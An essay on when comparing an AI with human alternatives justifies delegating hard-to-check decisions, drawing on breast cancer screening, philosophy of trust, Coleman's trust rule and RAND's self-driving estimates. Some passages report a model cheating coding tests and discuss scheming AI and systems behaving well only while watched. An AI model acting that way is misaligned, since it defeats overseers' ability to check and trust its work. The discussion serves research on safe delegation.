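# Trusting a fallible AI because nothing better is available: when comparison justifies delegating high-stakes decisions

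## The problem of relying on a system that nobody can check

People who delegate a decision to an AI system often cannot tell whether its answer is right. A common argument for delegating anyway is that people make mistakes too, so trusting the AI need only mean judging it the best option available. Decision theory and the philosophy of trust are as relevant as AI safety to how much this argument can justify when a wrong answer could kill people.

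Breast cancer screening is one example. On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, spoke on a panel about what AI could do in his hospitals. According to Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026), the system runs 11 hospitals and treats more than a million New Yorkers a year. Futurism, in *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, quotes him as saying that the system could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if it took on the regulatory challenge. Software would read the mammograms, and radiologists would see only the ones it flagged as abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, predicted that AI-only readings would injure and kill patients. The Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in Katz's hospitals, asked for tools that strengthen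 physicians' judgement rather than replace it.

Scans that a reader calls normal are hard to check. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious comes back for more tests, which usually settle the question soon, but a woman whose mammogram looks normal goes home. If the reader missed a tumour, it comes to light later as an interval cancer, which Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, describes as one diagnosed within the next two years or between two screening rounds. Researchers must wait even longer to be confident that a normal reading was correct. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of screening at Østfold Hospital in Norway, counted a woman as free of cancer only after two further negative rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

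Radiologists and AI software both miss cancers. The Østfold sample of 129,385 examinations contained 739 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 208 interval cancers, so about 22% were found only after a normal reading. Some of those tumours probably grew too fast for any reader to have seen them at screening, which puts the radiologists' true error rate below 22% by an unknown amount. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's screening programme, which also uses two readers for each scan, detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newest version of one commercial system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and to 44.5% of the interval cancers. The software would therefore have flagged many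 women whom the radiologists had cleared, but it gave a lower score to some whose cancers they had found. Healthy women can also get the highest score, so it does not establish that a woman has cancer.

### The parties and what they depend on

The hospital is the *principal*, the party who hands over a decision, and whoever reads the scans is the *delegate*, a role radiologists already fill. Radiology Business notes in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI* that Katz is an internist by training, so he probably can't check a radiologist's reading any better than he can check the software's. He has to delegate the scans either way, and can only choose which delegate to use.

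*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, whatever its motives. The hospital relies on its X-ray machines in this sense. *Trust* is reliance that leaves one open to harm at another's discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed. A radiologist who skims the last fifty scans of the day lets her patients down in a way that a clock cannot. Philosophers dispute whether trust also requires something more, such as goodwill, and *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites some who call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" on that ground.

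*Delegation* means letting another agent choose and accepting its choice without deciding the matter again. Katz's plan would delegate the decision on every scan that the software classifies as normal, because no doctor would look at those scans. In the British trial that NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, a specialist will still see every scan, with the software as an aid. But the trial tests whether one specialist can do most of the reading that now takes two, so the programme could come to rely much more on the software even while doctors keep the decision.

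People can trust a system and still decline to delegate to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to reject its help, verify it or delegate fully. They rejected or verified its help in 79.3% of the trials where they reported high trust, and delegated fully in only 48 of the 392 trials overall. A survey showing that doctors trust a program is therefore weak evidence that they would let it work alone.

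A *verifier* is a person, test or system that can tell whether a given answer is right. A biopsy can verify whether a suspicious lump is cancer, but a second radiologist is not strictly a verifier, because she may miss the same faint tumour for the same reason as her colleague. The *fallback* is the best option that remains if the principal does not delegate, including waiting. For a hospital considering the software, the fallback is whatever reading by doctors it can actually get, which varies from place to place. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, on "long, anxious waits" for results and on a workforce of which more than a fifth is due to retire by 2030. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, told the New York panel that AI first readings could help financially vulnerable hospitals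 keep offering mammograms at all. The comparison is different for a hospital that has two rested specialists for every scan.

### Three degrees of checkability

Some answers are easy to check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give mathematical proofs and formal verification of code as examples, and note that such tasks allow "trustless" delegation. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the reliability of whoever wrote it hardly matters. The check has to test what one cares about, though, and ordinary software tests often don't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when the coding task was impossible.

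A little algebra shows how much a usable check is worth. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Let $p_w$ be the chance that the worker gets the task right, $p_a$ the AI's chance, and $\phi$ the chance that the worker notices an AI error when there is one. On noticing an error she redoes the task herself. Delegating with a check then succeeds with probability

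$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi\,p_w .$$

In the illustration, $p_a$ is 0.65 and $p_w$ is 0.75, so the AI alone is less accurate than the worker. If she notices every error, their combined accuracy is about 0.91, and delegating beats working alone once she notices more than about 38% of the errors. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking, which the full model includes, and assumes that she never overturns a correct answer. A principal who can check may therefore gain from a delegate less reliable than herself. If she notices no errors ($\phi = 0$), the expression reduces to $p_a$, and the decision depends only on whether $p_a$ exceeds $p_w$.

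Other answers, such as a normal mammogram result, can be checked only late or with great effort. An interval cancer that exposes a missed tumour comes too late to correct the reading. The hospital can record such cases and, after enough years, use the record to estimate $p_a$ and $p_w$ for later patients, but the software changes in the meantime. Between the two versions in the study of commercial software, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Six years of follow-up on one version may therefore be a poor guide to the version that the hospital would install today.

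For a third group of questions, no available judge can check the answer better than the AI itself. Many of these arise in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on the next generation of AI and ultimately estimate the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). Suppose the agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the new system is safe. If all ten depend on one unproven assumption about how such systems work, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, and a reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be much too confident. Human researchers have no reliable way to grade that sort of judgement. Huang and colleagues offer the formula $\phi = 1 - e^{-\alpha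 s}$, where $s$ is the effort put into checking and $\alpha$ is the checker's ability to spot errors. If $\alpha$ is zero, checking catches no errors, however much effort goes into it.

Even if the truth about a scheming AI eventually came out, as it does with a tumour, developers might not be able to learn from it the way a hospital learns from its missed cancers and goes on screening. They might learn that a safety estimate was wrong only by releasing a dangerous system, and they may get no second attempt. Theory offers limited help. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an unbounded range of inputs. This rules out a universal test, but developers might still be able to verify a restricted system with a narrow job.

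These questions have become practical in 2026. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part in its trial at 30 sites over three years. In alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, writing in May 2026, cite published work on agents that optimise against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour. At this early stage, people still make most of the judgements behind a safety assessment, but under the plan they would hand over more of them as the agents improve.

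### The comparative argument

The case for Katz's plan, and for handing other hard-to-check decisions to AI, has a simple form:

1. Someone must decide, and putting the decision off also has consequences.
2. Every available decider makes mistakes.
3. This AI will probably make fewer mistakes than the other deciders, or less harmful ones.
4. So the principal should delegate to this AI.

The argument from comparison does not require proof that the AI is right in any particular case, which explains its appeal where nobody can check the AI's answers. The argument can still go wrong in three places.

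The comparison in premise 3 may be mistaken. According to Infobae, David Lubarsky, chief executive of Westchester Medical Center, told the New York panel that his hospital's software outperformed doctors on low-risk negative mammograms and failed in only 3 cases out of 10,000. That figure means little without the doctors' miss rate on the same women, because even a reader who called every scan normal would rarely be wrong. Cancer was present or soon to appear in about 73 of every 10,000 examinations in the Østfold sample, so such a reader would have been wrong about 73 times in 10,000, and less often among women already sorted as low-risk.

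A good average can also hide the errors that matter most. In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber imagines an adviser that gives the true answer 99% of the time and a biased one the other 1%, at an important moment. A test score may not measure the skill it seems to. Futurism describes a Stanford study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which chest X-ray tools built on frontier AI models did very well on medical benchmarks without receiving any images. This finding is a reason to ask how anyone measured "fewer mistakes", though it does not count directly against Katz's plan, because those tools are a different kind of program from dedicated mammography software.

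A hospital that compares only software and radiologists, however accurately, may also miss a better arrangement. In screening trials, researchers have assigned one radiologist to low-risk scans and two to high-risk ones, or added software as a third reader beside two doctors. Another option is to have radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared.

Finally, the conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true, because the best available option may still be unacceptable. Patients may want a person to be responsible for the reading, and as Huang and colleagues point out, an institution can have AI carry out a task while people remain responsible for it. Even the least error-prone candidate may also be too dangerous to use if the possible harm is very large or hard to reverse. If a hospital rejects both the software and the doctors, women go unscreened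 and some die of cancers that either reader would have found. But a developer that rejects every available assessor of a new AI system can leave the system switched off, so premise 1 has much less force in that case.

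## Is choosing the best available option a form of trust?

On the *comparative account of trust*, to trust an option is to be disposed to rely on it over the available alternatives. On this account, a hospital that uses software to read its scans because the software misses the fewest cancers trusts the software. Some social scientists hold similar views. Many philosophers think trust requires more, such as goodwill or accountability, and several of them conclude that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

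A hospital can decide who reads its scans without settling what "trust" means. But if it says that it trusts its software, and means only that it has nothing better, patients may conclude that the software is good.

### Trust as a choice between alternatives

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes trust from *confidence*. People have confidence when they expect things to go well and do not consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose one action over others even though someone else's behaviour may disappoint them. For example, parents who leave a child with a new babysitter could have stayed at home, and they will regret going out if the evening goes badly. By contrast, people whose confidence is disappointed blame something outside themselves. The distinction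 depends on whether people see a bad outcome as a possible result of their own choice, not on how likely it is.

By this standard, Katz would trust the software if he chose it over radiologists he could have kept. A woman who gets a letter saying her mammogram looked normal, and never wonders who read the scan, has confidence in the screening programme. If the hospital let her pick the reader, her confidence could become trust. Luhmann thinks elections have a similar effect on confidence in politics, at least for voters whose party wins.

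Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust: to call someone trustworthy is to say that he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with him. How likely is "enough" depends on the stakes and the fallback, and a threshold formula can make this exact. The definition allows for trust in an AI system, but it also covers cases that few people would call trust. Suppose that a man with a burst appendix, days from any hospital, lets a frightened medical student operate because he will die otherwise. A one-in-five chance of success is high enough for him to go ahead, yet he might well say that he does not trust the student at all.

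The economist Oliver Williamson objected that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with that conditional, but they think the probability rests on a set of beliefs about the delegate, and that these beliefs are what trust consists of. They write the degree of trust as a product:

$$\text{degree of trust} = O \times A \times W$$

Here $O$ is how strongly the principal believes the delegate will have the opportunity to do the task, $A$ how strongly she believes in its ability, and $W$ how strongly she believes it will actually do the task. The formula assumes the three are independent. Suppose two radiologists both work with good images ($O$ = 0.95). One is highly skilled but exhausted ($A$ = 0.98, $W$ = 0.80), and the other is fresh but poorly trained ($A$ = 0.80, $W$ = 0.98). The degree of trust is about 0.74 in both cases, so the hospital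 could not tell from that number alone that a shorter list of scans would help the exhausted radiologist and a course would help the other.

The degree of trust can take any value between 0 and 1, but the decision to delegate is yes or no. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, that decision also depends on the risk the principal is prepared to accept and the other delegations or actions open to her. They also allow for an "acceptable damage" threshold, beyond which she will refuse to delegate however unlikely the loss. Alternatives therefore matter mainly to the decision. They appear in only one of the seven beliefs that make up trust, the principal's belief that she depends on the delegate, either *strongly*, because she needs it, or *weakly*, because relying on it is better than not relying on it. Weak dependence is just the judgement that the delegate is the best option, and it is not included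 in the formula for the degree of trust.

I take this separation to be the most useful thing in these accounts.

A hospital that loses its radiologists may have a good reason to delegate to software, even though the loss is no evidence that the software is more reliable than it was before.

### Trusting for want of an alternative

If the radiologists have all retired and the hospital cannot hire others, its trust in the software can turn back into what Luhmann calls confidence, as he says happens when voters decide that the ballot changes nothing. He writes that nobody can opt out of modern economies and political systems, and that "there is no rational basis for accepting what is unavoidable". A manager who knows the software's miss rate and worries about it may merely depend on it rather than have confidence in it, since confident people put the possibility of disappointment out of their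 minds.

A runner can be in the same position. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust wooden bridges or the churned-up ground on either side of them. A runner who doesn't trust the ground still relies on it because she has nowhere else to step, so she tests it as she goes.

"We trust it because there is no alternative" confuses a reason to rely on software with evidence that it will perform well. Suppose the software reads 90% of difficult scans correctly and the hospital's doctors read 95%. The hospital keeps the doctors. If they leave and the only replacement gets 80% right, the hospital has reason to switch to the software, even though the software is no more accurate than before.

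Trusting an AI because there is "no alternative" makes more sense if the phrase means "no acceptable alternative", as it usually does. A hospital without radiologists, for example, could stop screening patients. Luhmann gives the example of a sick person who sees a doctor instead of suffering alone. Her visit may be practically unavoidable and still be her choice, and he concedes that it can be described either as unavoidable confidence in medicine or as a risky decision. Whether a hospital trusts its software may then depend on how it describes its own position, so Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust is a poor guide to whether the reliance is justified. The distinction is still a reason to ask anyone who claims to have no alternative to an AI system what would happen if they didn't use it.

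Delegating can also destroy the alternatives. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the worry that specialists who always defer to a system will lose the skill to check it or to cope when it fails. A hospital might choose the software over a strong team of radiologists today and find in ten years that it has no radiologists able to take the work back. Its original comparison would then be of little use in judging its current options.

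### Why some philosophers say that AI cannot be trusted

Annette Baier, whose 1986 article shaped most later philosophical work on trust, held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Her view explains why broken trust feels like betrayal. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) imagines a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month. He relies on her to leave again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her, and if she stays home he has no right to feel betrayed. A patient who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years trusts her in a way the thief does not trust the homeowner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour, but most people would not call him trustworthy.

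Goodwill may not be what distinguishes trust from reliance, though. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust people is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. The doctor fits this account because she has taken on a duty of care. The account also explains why a thief who relies on a homeowner being out has no complaint if the homeowner is in, since the homeowner never made a commitment to be out.

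Software has no goodwill, and it is hard to see how it could make a commitment. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues nonetheless adapt Hawley's account to machines in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On their view, trusting an AI system means accepting some risk and believing that the system will keep to a particular "contract", which has to be stated. They give the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If users learn that it is usually right about one type of case, they can trust it on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. A contract for mammography software might cap the share of cancers it misses in women of a given age on a given scanner.

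Jacovi and colleagues say the developer is obliged to honour the contract, so this looks like trust in the developer rather than in the software. Nguyen reports that Sanford Goldberg takes a similar view of designed objects in general, but Nguyen disagrees. A climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what the manufacturer intended. Machine-learning systems can also behave in ways their makers neither understand nor control.

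Critics also deny that AI can be trusted because it cannot be held accountable. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on an obligation, and the patient can blame her if she neglects it. Hatherley argues that it would make no sense to blame an AI system for a fatal misdiagnosis, so people would look to its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. The philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen raises the same problem for research. Scientists depend on colleagues' results that they cannot check, and on the standard view this requires trust between people who can hold one another accountable. Scientists depend just as much on an opaque AI tool, but it cannot be held accountable for its errors. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) describe the most general version of the argument, which holds that trusting any artefact is a category mistake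 because artefacts take no part in people's shared moral life. They illustrate this by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car.

Nguyen answers that people do feel betrayed by objects and are not confused when they say so. He quotes an earthquake survivor for whom the ground's betrayal felt like "the ultimate treachery". He argues that one form of trust, though he does not claim it is the only one, is an attitude of not questioning that something will do its task. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept its performance at once and to deflect doubts about it. After a driver swerved across a highway and hit him head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their motives, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust, in objects as well as people, as a basic stance that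 comes before the ability to form any justified beliefs.

On Nguyen's account, people can trust an AI system, but choosing it as the best option does not amount to trusting it. The hospital that compares miss rates is still questioning the software. It begins to trust the software when it stops questioning the result for each scan, as it would under Katz's plan for the scans that the software clears. It could still audit the software in general. Nguyen compares this to a psychologist who studies how memory fails but still accepts her own memory of breakfast.

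This sort of trust is useful because nobody has time to question everything. But it is a particular danger for comparative arguments, because a comparison goes out of date when the vendor changes the software or the hospital hires better readers, and people who are in the habit of not questioning are slow to repeat it.

### Whether justified reliance is enough

A defender of Katz's plan can accept the critics' definition of trust. The comparative argument concludes that the principal should delegate, and delegation requires only justified reliance. If the software finds more cancers and does less harm than the doctors, its lack of goodwill is no reason for the hospital to reject it. Hatherley himself accepts that AI can be reliable, and suggests the term "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

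I think this reply mostly succeeds, but motives come back as evidence.

 

An employer who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions may stop when the sanctions end, and anyone relying on him needs to know that. The same would be true of an AI system that performed well only because its testers were watching. Even a principal who cares only about reliability therefore has to ask what produced the good record and whether it will continue in new conditions. For mammography software, that depends mostly on whether the scanners and patients resemble those in the tests, while for a system capable of scheming it also depends on the system's aims.

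The interests of whoever runs the system also matter. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses software to predict people's future illnesses and raise their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the software, but a customer may reasonably distrust it even if its predictions are accurate, because the insurer profits from high risk scores. A system can only be the best available for a particular purpose, and the customer's purpose differs from the insurer's.

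In medical ethics, Hatherley quotes Alex John London, who wrote in 2019 that if the goal is to secure trust among stakeholders, a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives" must be a central concern. Hatherley objects that accuracy only makes a system reliable. This counts against the view that accuracy is sufficient for trust, but London wrote only that it is a central concern, and someone can accept that while agreeing with Hatherley about what trust is.

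Hatherley also has a practical worry that if AI systems outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will in effect depend on something they cannot trust in the full sense. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and follow treatment. A comparison of accuracy on scans would leave out any loss of these benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of women attend screening and radiologists find 70% of the cancers among them, so the programme finds 49% of all cancers. If software finds 75% but attendance drops to 65%, the programme finds slightly under 49%, assuming that cancer is equally common among the women who stay away. The worry may be weaker for mammograms than for a family doctor's care, because most women never meet the radiologist who reads their scan. Hatherley also limits his argument to trust between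 individuals, while trust in institutions may be what brings women to screening.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

A doctor who delegates a decision to software and sees its result still has to decide what to believe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when people recognise an authority, its judgement should replace their own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. Lange calls this view, applied to AI systems, *AI preemptionism*. The main argument for it is comparative. If the authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its answer every time, because mixing in your own opinion will only lower your accuracy.

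Suppose that the software answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 correctly, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the software is right on 27 of those. If the doctor overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Suppose instead that she overrules it only five times, when she knows something the software did not, such as a lump she felt during an examination, and that she is right in four of the five. Accuracy then rises to 93%. The software's better track record is therefore a good reason for her not to overrule it on a general impression, but a much weaker reason when she has specific information that it lacked.

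Lange rejects preemptionism for AI on several grounds. An authority may overlook something that the layperson knows, and a system with an impressive record makes people assume that it has taken everything into account. Systems that shape what people read and believe can also entrench their own errors, and they give fewer signs of being wrong than a human expert who hesitates or contradicts herself. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left from which to learn. He proposes instead that the AI's output should be one strong reason among others. The user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

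- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. This is closer to Zagzebski's view than the word "weighing" suggests, since the AI's answer still prevails in ordinary cases. The conditions also require abilities that users may lack. A doctor can tell that she felt a lump but may be unable to tell what information an opaque system used. On questions where no available judge can check the AI, users may see no pattern in its recurring errors, and there may be no comparably reliable authority to disagree with it. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify for this kind of deference. Narrow medical imaging tools come close if they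 have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

His standard applies to belief, and a principal can reasonably delegate to a system that falls short of it. If the software is right 60% of the time on some hard class of scans and the best available reader is right 50% of the time, the hospital does better to act on the software's answer, although nobody should be confident that any particular answer is correct. A doctor who has to follow the software can keep her own opinion and write it down. The hospital can then use later diagnoses to check which of them was right when they disagreed.

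## How stakes and alternatives set the reliability required

A delegate that is right 60% of the time is good enough for some decisions, while even 99% would be too low for others. The reliability a principal should demand depends on what she gains if the delegate performs well, what she loses if it performs badly, and what she would get without it.

### Coleman's rule with a fallback

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), treats trust as a bet on someone else's behaviour. His rule, which Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, writes as $pG > (1-p)L$, is to trust when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Here $p$ is the chance that the delegate performs well, $G$ is the gain if it does and $L$ is the loss if it doesn't. Coleman measures both in utility, meaning how much the outcome matters to the principal, rather than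 in money. Rearranged, the rule is to place trust when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G} .$$

If the loss is nine times the gain, the odds of good performance must be better than nine to one, so its probability $p$ must exceed 0.90.

The rule implicitly gives a principal who declines to trust a payoff of zero. A hospital that turns down the software gets whatever its doctors can provide, which may be much better or much worse than zero. Let $V$ be the value of that fallback. Delegating is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, and it beats the fallback when

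$$pG - (1-p)L > V, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > p^* = \frac{V+L}{G+L} .$$

The *threshold* $p^*$ is the lowest probability of good performance at which delegating beats the fallback.

Suppose that at three hospitals a correct AI reading of a scan is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −90. The first hospital's fallback is worth 0, so the AI must be right at least 90% of the time to match it. The second has two rested specialists for every scan, which makes its fallback worth 5 and raises the threshold to 95%. The third has lost its radiologists and has a long queue of unread scans, so its fallback is worth −40 and its threshold is only 50%.

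If all three hospitals are offered software that is right on 80% of scans at each of them, using it is worth an average of −10 per scan (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90). Only the third hospital should use it, because its alternative is worth −40. Even there, the software is expected to do more harm than good with each reading.

The formula also gives the highest error rate a principal should tolerate, $1 - p^* = (G-V)/(G+L)$. If the loss from a wrong answer is 9,990 instead of 90 and the fallback is worth 0, the tolerable error rate drops from one in ten to one in a thousand. A fallback worth −40 makes that rate five times as high, as it did at the lower stakes, but the delegate still has to be right 99.5% of the time. The lack of a better option can therefore justify using a mediocre delegate when the losses are moderate, but it is a much weaker justification when they are enormous, unless the fallback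 is enormously bad too.

Coleman's original version gives the same answers if the principal measures gains and losses relative to the fallback. For the third hospital, a correct reading is 50 better than the fallback and a wrong one is 50 worse, so a 50% chance of a correct reading is enough. People make mistakes when they judge the options against different baselines, for example by comparing the software with a perfect reader and the doctors with no reader at all.

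Safeguards also change the threshold. Furlong reports Humphrey and Schmitz's version of the rule, which subtracts the cost of safeguards and monitoring from the gain. A safeguard is worth its cost only if it makes errors less likely or less harmful. Suppose the first hospital adds a check to every scan. The check costs 2 per scan and reduces the loss from a wrong reading from 90 to 40, because some missed tumours are found sooner. The threshold then falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

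All these numbers are the principal's own estimates, and other people may benefit from changing them. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes present the cost of recruiting friends and family as a benefit, so that joining looks rational. A software vendor could do something similar with $V$. If it persuaded the first hospital that the hospital's future without the software is worth −40, the threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 without the vendor making any claim about the software.

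### Rare errors that cost a great deal

The threshold formula treats every wrong answer as equally costly. When costs differ, a lower error rate may not mean less harm.

Suppose that a person errs in 10% of cases, at a cost of 1 each time. Her expected loss is 0.10 per case. An AI system makes the same sort of error in only 2% of cases, but in a further 0.1% it makes a grave error that costs 100. Its expected loss is

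$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 0.12 .$$

The AI errs about a fifth as often as the person but is still the worse choice. Removing all of its ordinary errors would only reduce its expected loss to the same level as hers. Its developers would do better to cut its grave errors from 0.1% to 0.07%, which would lower its expected loss to 0.09.

A test can easily miss this. In a trial of 1,000 cases, the AI has a 37% chance of making no grave errors, and it will then appear to lose about 0.02 per case, compared with the person's 0.10. Distinguishing a grave-error rate of 0.1% from the break-even rate of 0.08% would take something like 100,000 cases.

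Fatal crashes raise the same difficulty for self-driving cars. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), automated cars would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could say with 99% confidence that they were safer than human drivers. A study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* puts the distance at hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Minor crashes are much more common, so researchers can compare them far sooner. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of these cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet."

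Serious errors may also affect particular people. The roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) discusses a widely used vision system that Koopman's team tested. When the team added a little visual noise, the system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests throughout long stretches of video, though a human viewer could see them plainly. Few pedestrians wear such vests, so the fault might barely affect an overall detection rate, even though the people who wear them often work in the road.

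### What waiting is worth

A principal who doesn't delegate today can still delegate next year. If she waits, she loses whatever a good delegate would have achieved in the meantime, but waiting is worthwhile if she learns enough to avoid a bad one.

Suppose she makes one large decision a year for ten years, again with a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and a fallback worth 0. She thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be right 99% of the time, which would make it worth 9 a year, or 85% of the time, which would make it worth −5 a year. She would learn which is true after a year of study, whether or not she used the system during that year.

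If she commits now for all ten years, she can expect 20, the average of 90 and −50. If she studies the system for a year first and adopts it only if it is good, she can expect 40.5, because she has an even chance of nine good years. If she starts now but can stop after a year, she can expect 42.5, because she would lose only 5 before dropping a bad system.

So she should start at once if she can undo the decision, and wait if she can't, even though committing now would be better than never delegating. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open *option value*. It is large here because the bad system does lasting damage and a year is enough to identify it. If she learned nothing from the year of study, waiting would only reduce the value of the same irrevocable choice from 20 to 18, because nine years would be left.

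People often can't tell in advance whether a decision can be undone. A hospital can cancel a software contract, but that does not bring back the radiologists who have left. Stopping also does not undo the harm people suffered in the first year, and that harm might be severe enough to make returning to the previous arrangement impossible. This concern motivates many proposals to slow AI development.

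### RAND's estimate of the cost of delay

The best-known attempt to estimate the effects of this sort of delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. They compared road deaths in the United States under different rules for admitting self-driving cars. The permissive rule allowed consumers to use the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the strict rules required the cars to be 75% or 90% safer.

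Users of the model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) supply the assumptions, including how fast self-driving cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, how much they increase traffic, and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The model then estimates deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. It does not predict how fast the technology will improve.

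RAND modeled 500 futures for autonomous vehicles, and *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first.

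Most of the other futures gave similar results. Passages from the study in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* say the permissive rule did better in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. At best, the strict rules led to about as many deaths as the permissive one, and Kalra and Groves found this only where the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

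That judgement is the study's most important assumption. It implies that regulators who wait will learn little, and later evidence counts against it. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, yet IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that one company's cars, operating in four cities, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The finding is limited in scale and covers crashes that people would normally report to the police, not deaths. But it suggests that a company can achieve well over a 10% advantage with a restricted fleet before the public can buy the cars.

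The permissive rule also requires someone to know that the cars are 10% safer, and a margin that small is hard to establish when fatal crashes are so rare. Kalra conceded this to the San Francisco Chronicle: "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (Said 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). Cars that seemed 10% safer in testing could turn out to be 10% more dangerous on the road, and many people might die before the difference was clear.

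William Widen, a law professor who took part in the roundtable with Koopman, objected to companies that might deploy cars while they are still less safe than people, in the hope of improving them later. He called this a "losses now, gains later" justification and compared it to using people on the highways as guinea pigs. RAND's calculation does not support deploying such cars, because the cars in it are safer than human drivers from the first day. But a company that cannot measure a 10% safety advantage cannot rule out that its cars are less safe than human drivers, as in the case Widen describes.

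Koopman said in the same discussion that he had originally set the required safety at 10 to 100 times that of human drivers, partly to allow for the real world being harder than the tests. Ten times safer means 90% safer, so the bottom of his range matches RAND's strictest rule. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because RAND assumed the cars were as safe as stated when it counted the deaths under each rule, while Koopman was allowing for the chance that they were not.

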